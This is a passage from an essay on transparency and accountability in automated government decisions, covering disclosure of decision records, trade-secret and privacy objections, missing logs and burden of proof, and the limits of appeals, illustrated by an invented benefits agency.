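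In *Canada says a human always decides your visa*, Jagannathan interviewed Yameena Ansari, an immigration lawyer, who said that applicants have no formal way to challenge how the system classified them and that the records they can obtain contain no simple indication of whether automated triage played a role. The department replied that refused applicants receive written reasons and can ask it to reconsider. It also said that its automated tools do not make decisions, which is hard to reconcile with its own assessment, since the software approves eligibility in the simplest cases. If each file listed the applicant's tier, lawyers could at least compare refusal rates and waiting times between tiers.

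### Objections to opening the records

Suppliers often object that their methods are trade secrets. Cobbe and colleagues mention an Australian case in which an applicant could not find out how a program calculated rental subsidies because it was another organisation's intellectual property. The EU court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would endanger a trade secret. It held that the organisation must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. The Houston judge wrote that the right remedy would be to strike down a policy based on secret algorithms and keep the algorithms secret. That remedy protects people without exposing the supplier's code, but the agency can no longer use the software.

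Disclosing records only to a court can leave errors undetected. A judge who saw the cleaner's two wages would have no reason to doubt them, because only the cleaner and the former employer know that the job ended in January. The agency should therefore always give people their own data and the reasons for the decision, and use confidential disclosure only for the formula, the code and information about others.

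Other people's privacy raises a similar problem. The expert in CK's case wanted the company to list the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's. CK could have used the list to check whether the explanation was true, but it contained other customers' data. The EU court again let an authority or court see the data and decide what to pass on. An authority could compare the scores itself and tell CK only whether the company had applied the rule consistently.

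Agencies also worry that people will use the records to cheat. This can justify withholding some fraud checks, such as the exact difference between two records that triggers an investigation. But agencies should still disclose the income limit, which the law makes public, and the wages they counted, which an honest claimant needs to spot a mistake. Secrecy can also make the problem worse. Das and colleagues suggest that applicants who have to guess the criteria may tailor or misrepresent their information, which gives officials more to verify, though they did not measure how often this happens. They also expect online advice to help people with typical cases most. People with unusual circumstances, who are probably more likely to have their cases flagged, would benefit least.

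Some records are too technical for most claimants. Cobbe and colleagues question why members of the public should have to evaluate the models that make decisions about them. An agency can send the claimant one page in plain language and offer the full decision record to an adviser or tribunal. The page should draw on fields already in the log to show the facts used, the rule, the result, the roles of the software and the official, and how to appeal.

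### When the agency cannot produce the log

Suppose the tribunal asks for the cleaner's record and the agency has lost it. A strict rule would require the cleaner to prove that the official overlooked the letter, which is impossible without the record. At the other extreme, the tribunal could award the benefit whenever a log is missing. If that happened in 50 appeals a year, half of those claimants were over the income limit, and each award was 72 pounds a week, the agency would pay about 94,000 pounds a year to people who weren't entitled to it.

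British benefits law offers a better starting point. In *Kerr v Department for Social Development* (2004), the House of Lords described a benefit claim as a joint investigation. Claimants must supply the information they have, and the department must take the steps needed to trace information available only to it. Under this approach, the cleaner would still have to provide the employer's letter and the current payslips. The agency would have to show which data it used, which version of the software it ran and what the official read.

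If the agency could not produce the record, the tribunal should assume that the official had not considered the letter, and decide the claim again on the available evidence. The agency would lose any argument that depended on the missing record, but the cleaner would not win automatically. The agency is also the only party that can prevent the record from being lost.

The rule should be stricter when the agency demands money back or accuses someone of fraud. In these cases the agency is making the claim, so it should have to prove it, and it should withdraw the demand if it lacks the necessary records. In the Horizon prosecutions, English courts in effect put the burden of proof on the accused.

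A tribunal should be more lenient with an agency that deleted a record on schedule than with one that lost it early or deleted it after an appeal had begun. If somebody brings a claim after ten years, the tribunal should not assume that the missing record would have hurt the agency's case just because the agency obeyed data protection law. But the agency should have to produce the retention rule and the log entry for the deletion. Otherwise, it could describe any inconvenient loss as routine.

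### People who never appeal

These rights help only people who use them. The invented agency's audit suggested that it wrongly refuses about 1,125 unflagged claims a year. If 5% of those claimants appeal, about 56 have a chance of a correction and almost 1,070 remain without the benefit. Some won't appeal because they assume the computer is right, and others because they miss the deadline or have no adviser. People who receive slightly less than they should may never notice the error.

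The number of successful appeals is not a measure of how many such mistakes there are. In *Mathews*, the two sides gave the Supreme Court reversal rates for disability decisions that ranged from 58.6% of certain appealed decisions to 3.3% overall. The higher rate covers only people who persisted with an appeal, and the lower one counts every unappealed decision as correct. Only a check of randomly chosen decisions could have shown how many unappealed decisions were wrong.

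The applicant with the score of 0.97 is unlikely to be in that check, because the invented agency audits only one in 225 unflagged cases. The audit is more likely to help indirectly, if auditors find the same holiday-pay mistake in another person's file and the agency then searches the log for everyone affected.
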